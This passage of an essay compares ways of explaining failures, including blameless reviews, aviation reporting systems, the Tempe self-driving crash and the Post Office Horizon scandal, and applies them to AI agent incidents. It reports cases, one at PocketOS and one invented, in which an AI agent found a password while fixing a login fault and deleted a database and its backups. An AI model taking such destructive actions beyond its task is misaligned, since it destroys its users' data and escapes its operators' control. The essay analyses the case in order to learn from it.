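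Desai measured how widely the deaths were spread and did not test how anyone described them. But the study suggests that "the engineer was careless" can be almost as unhelpful as "there was an outage". Both explanations make the cause seem local, and dismissing the engineer leaves the password where it was.

*Driven to Distraction* found a related problem in accident reports that American operators of natural gas pipelines filed between 2002 and 2012. After failures caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes, probably because an organization has limited attention and human error takes up a disproportionate share of it. Operators learned less from failures with other causes, which seem to have attracted less attention.

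These results support both sides of the argument. The weaker learning after other kinds of failure suggests that people pay less attention when no human seems to be at fault, which is a reason to worry about event framing. But the rise in other failures suggests that blaming human error has drawbacks too. When Amazon attributed an outage at its cloud business to "user error" and "not AI", it gave its staff more reason to check permissions than to check the coding tool.

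### Protecting the people who report

The main argument for removing blame is that people can't analyse a failure they never hear about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the crash led to the first American reporting system.

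That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots would be less willing to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The regulator may still find that the pilot broke a rule, even when it imposes no penalty.

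Dekker and Laursen (2007) write in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* that the aviation reporting system received about 30,000 reports a year by the early 2000s. Experts study the reports, send alerts to manufacturers and airlines, and publish newsletters. Because their resources are limited, they often just pass on accounts of near misses to people who might face the same situation. Checking whether the industry has changed anything is largely outside the system's job. So although a large number of reports shows that people are willing to speak, it doesn't by itself show that anyone has corrected the errors.

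Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law so that the authorities may not disclose who made a report or use it to prosecute that person. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse, and a person must report within 72 hours to be sure of it.

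Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new reporting system, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation group. Most of this often-quoted increase came from less serious events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of the more serious events, in which aircraft came too close to each other, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots, who already had a reporting system, increased their reports by just over 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

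The new law also made it illegal not to report. Controllers may have filed more reports because they feared punishment for staying silent, because they no longer feared punishment for speaking, or because managers had held briefings about the system. We can't tell from the figures which of these caused the increase. There is some evidence from the Netherlands that fear of punishment matters by itself. According to Flight International, the number of incident reports by Dutch controllers halved after the police prosecuted three of them over a runway event at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

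Danish officials also used the reports to correct problems. They noticed many cases of aircraft entering or nearly entering a runway without permission, and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. They ran a safety campaign from autumn 2002. In Christensen's figures for Danish private aviation, such events rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. The early rise may partly reflect better reporting. The later fall is more encouraging, because the total number of reports stayed high.

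### Confessions that end an inquiry

People sometimes report errors even when they fear punishment. Dekker and Laursen followed an unnamed organization of 1,400 employees for two years while it changed from a punitive reporting system to a confidential one. At first, staff reported incidents to their managers, who usually responded with a reprimand or extra training. Staff readily confessed, because a quick admission of "human error" satisfied the manager and prevented awkward questions. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," one of them said, adding that the manager had encouraged this.

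After the change, staff could report to a safety team of people who did the same work. The team found more causes in its investigations, and in its reports it tried to explain why the employee's action had made sense at the time instead of stating what the employee "should have" done. More people reported incidents, and in interviews they said they did so mainly because they felt they could make a difference, rather than because they wouldn't be punished.

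The study covers one organization and relies largely on interviews, so it can't show how common this is. Still, it identifies an easily missed risk in decision framing. Someone who says "I over-relied on the agent" takes responsibility, but the admission can also end the discussion before investigators learn what they need to know, which is why relying on the agent seemed reasonable. For example, it may have performed well for months, or approving every step may have taken too long.

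### Blameless reviews still name decisions

Many software companies have borrowed these ideas and hold a blameless review after an outage, which looks for causes without punishing the people who report them. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident give a detailed account of what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Google's engineers recommend similar reviews in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Their sample review lists the repairs the team has to make, with an owner for each.

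A blameless review is therefore quite different from event framing. For the invented firm whose AI agent erased its customer records, the three kinds of account might look like this.

| | Event framing | Disciplinary inquiry | Blameless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Data was lost in an outage | The engineer let an agent destroy the database | The agent found a password while fixing a login fault and deleted the database |
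| Why it was possible | Not stated | The engineer was careless | We stored the password where the agent could read it, and we kept no second copy |
| What changes | Not stated | The engineer gets a warning | One engineer moves the password by Friday; another sets up separate backups by the end of the month |
| What the next engineer may do after a near miss | Assume it was bad luck | Hide it | Report it |

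The last row is a prediction. Most of the evidence for blameless reviews in software comes from engineers who use and recommend them. These reviews can also fail, for example when a team agrees on repairs but never makes them, or discusses the engineer's actions in detail but avoids discussing the executive who set the deadline.

GAIN Working Group E considers a "no-blame" culture, in which nobody ever faces consequences, neither feasible nor desirable, because a few people deliberately do dangerous things and their colleagues would think it unfair to excuse them. It recommends a "just culture", in which everyone knows beforehand which behaviour is unacceptable. In the foreword to the group's guide, the psychologist James Reason writes that aviation organizations that have tried this judge people culpable for only about 10 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events. New Zealand's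 aviation authority treats recklessness as unacceptable but tries not to punish ordinary negligence.

These protections are for individuals who report what they know, so they are a weak argument for letting a company publish a vague account of its own failure. A controller who loses a licence also loses their livelihood, and usually has no power to redesign the airport, whereas a company can redesign its product and often has more to gain from secrecy than its employees do. Denmark kept the names confidential but published regular summaries, which from 2004 included analysis of the problems and the authority's response. Any confidential scheme for AI incidents, such as California's, could do the same.

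### Who designs a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some failures should be attributed to a system rather than a person. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he describes systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means one failure leads rapidly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. In such systems, small faults that would be harmless alone can combine into a disaster. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable in the long run, even if rare.

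Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island accident. He thought that blaming its operators overlooked the underlying problem, since better operators would eventually face some other combination of faults. This impersonal explanation is a serious one, and it may also apply to some failures of AI agents, which combine models, tools, passwords and other companies' services in ways that no single engineer has examined.

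But people decide how complex and how tightly coupled a system is. At PocketOS, where one command from an AI agent erased both the database and its backups, delaying permanent deletion by a day or keeping a copy elsewhere would have loosened the coupling. Perrow argued that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because their accidents are too catastrophic to accept, and should restrict or improve other dangerous systems. Under his theory, responsibility shifts from the operator to those who choose to build and run the system.

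An impersonal explanation can also be right when people followed a correct process but the outcome was bad, which Dahlin and colleagues call a "spurious failure". A carefully tested cancer detector that misses one unusual tumour may be an example. They also describe "spurious successes", in which a bad process leads to a good outcome. An agent with far too much access may work for a year without deleting anything, and its owners may conclude that the access is safe. When either is common, organizations find it harder to learn, because outcomes are a poor guide to which decisions need correcting.

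### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

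The board also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision among the contributing causes, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticized Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

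The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She only partly resembles the operators who become moral crumple zones, because she had a real duty to watch the road and investigators found that she neglected it.

Correcting the errors depended less on whether Vasquez deserved punishment than on whether the inquiry looked beyond her. Her conviction did not change the software. Uber put a second person back in its test cars, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and changed how its software responded to a possible collision. These changes addressed weaknesses that would have endangered pedestrians no matter who was in the driver's seat. The board could recommend changes to Uber, Arizona and federal regulators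 because it didn't have to choose a single culprit.

### The Post Office's missing money

In the British Post Office scandal, the impersonal explanation was true, but the institutions in charge refused to believe it. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, began to find shortfalls in their accounts, and many said the computer must be wrong. The Post Office usually demanded that they make up the missing money, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

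The law made the sub-postmasters' explanation hard to prove. Until 1999, English law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Courts therefore treated an unexplained shortfall as evidence of dishonesty.

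In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. One could record the same cash delivery more than once, so a branch seemed to be missing money it had never received. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

"The computer lost the money" was thus much closer to the truth than "the sub-postmaster stole it", so talk of glitches is not always an evasion. The case also shows that blaming a person can prevent repairs. When the Post Office explained a shortfall as theft or carelessness, it had less reason to look for a fault in the software.

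Yet the impersonal explanation was true only of the missing money. The convictions resulted from decisions. People wrote and tested the software, staff at Fujitsu knew about some of its faults, and people at the Post Office continued to prosecute and failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defendants. Dijkstra would have objected even to calling the faults "bugs". The inquiry that corrected these errors had to accept an impersonal explanation for the shortfalls but not for the prosecutions.

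In both the Tempe and Post Office cases, the person closest to the technology took the criminal blame, while the organization held most of the information about how the system worked. The two cases have this in common even though their lessons seem opposite, since Tempe shows the danger of blaming only the machine's nearest operator, and the Post Office case began with operators who rightly blamed the machine. Presuming that software is sound would be especially risky for AI systems, whose developers warn users about mistakes.

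### From one AI failure to the next

An error by one AI system can affect how people see unrelated AI systems. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), with 13 studies and 3,724 participants. Participants read about an algorithm or a person making an error in a public service, such as allocating government benefits, and then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to fail. They generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

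This tendency could help or hinder correction. Copies of the same model are alike, so a failure in one is a good reason to check the rest, just as a design defect in one aircraft is a reason to inspect every aircraft of that type. But two agencies may use systems with different data, designs and safeguards. If people distrust both after one fails, the more careful agency gets less credit for its care and has less reason to pay for it.

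The studies measured what the public expected and did not examine engineers' repairs, but they suggest a motive for companies to leave AI out of their explanations. A company that writes "a technical fault" or "user error" may hope to keep customers from losing confidence in all its AI products. A more specific explanation might protect that confidence honestly. If the company says that an agent had a password it didn't need, customers can ask whether other agents have one too, instead of assuming that every agent is equally dangerous.

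A firm could also use complaints about its AI to choose repairs. Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of blame (ignorance, diminished control and condemnation) and give typical complaints for each. For the deleted database, those complaints might suggest the following repairs.

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | Repair it suggests for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "The system just did it" | Record and explain the agent's steps |
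| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | Require a person's approval before any deletion |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | Decide which actions no agent may take, and enforce the limit |

The scheme is attractive because it starts by treating the machine as the agent, which most people find natural, and uses that framing to look for human decisions. Killoran and Park insist that an AI system can't itself be responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and can't make amends. They point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause either, but still attach responsibility to decisions about design and use.

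The scheme is still an untested proposal, though. A complaint may fit more than one category, and angry customers may condemn a system that mainly needed a clearer explanation. Customers who hear only about an outage also can't complain that an agent took control from its operator, so a firm that uses event framing loses evidence that the method depends on.

There also appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 of whether teams correct an AI system's errors differently from a human colleague's. Researchers could give engineering teams the same faulty change to a program, tell some that an AI agent made it and others that a colleague did, and compare the repairs. The pipeline study suggests that teams might pay less attention to an error without a human author. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that teams might restrict every agent they use. They might also just ask the agent to try again,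 which is quick and easy and leaves its permissions unchanged.
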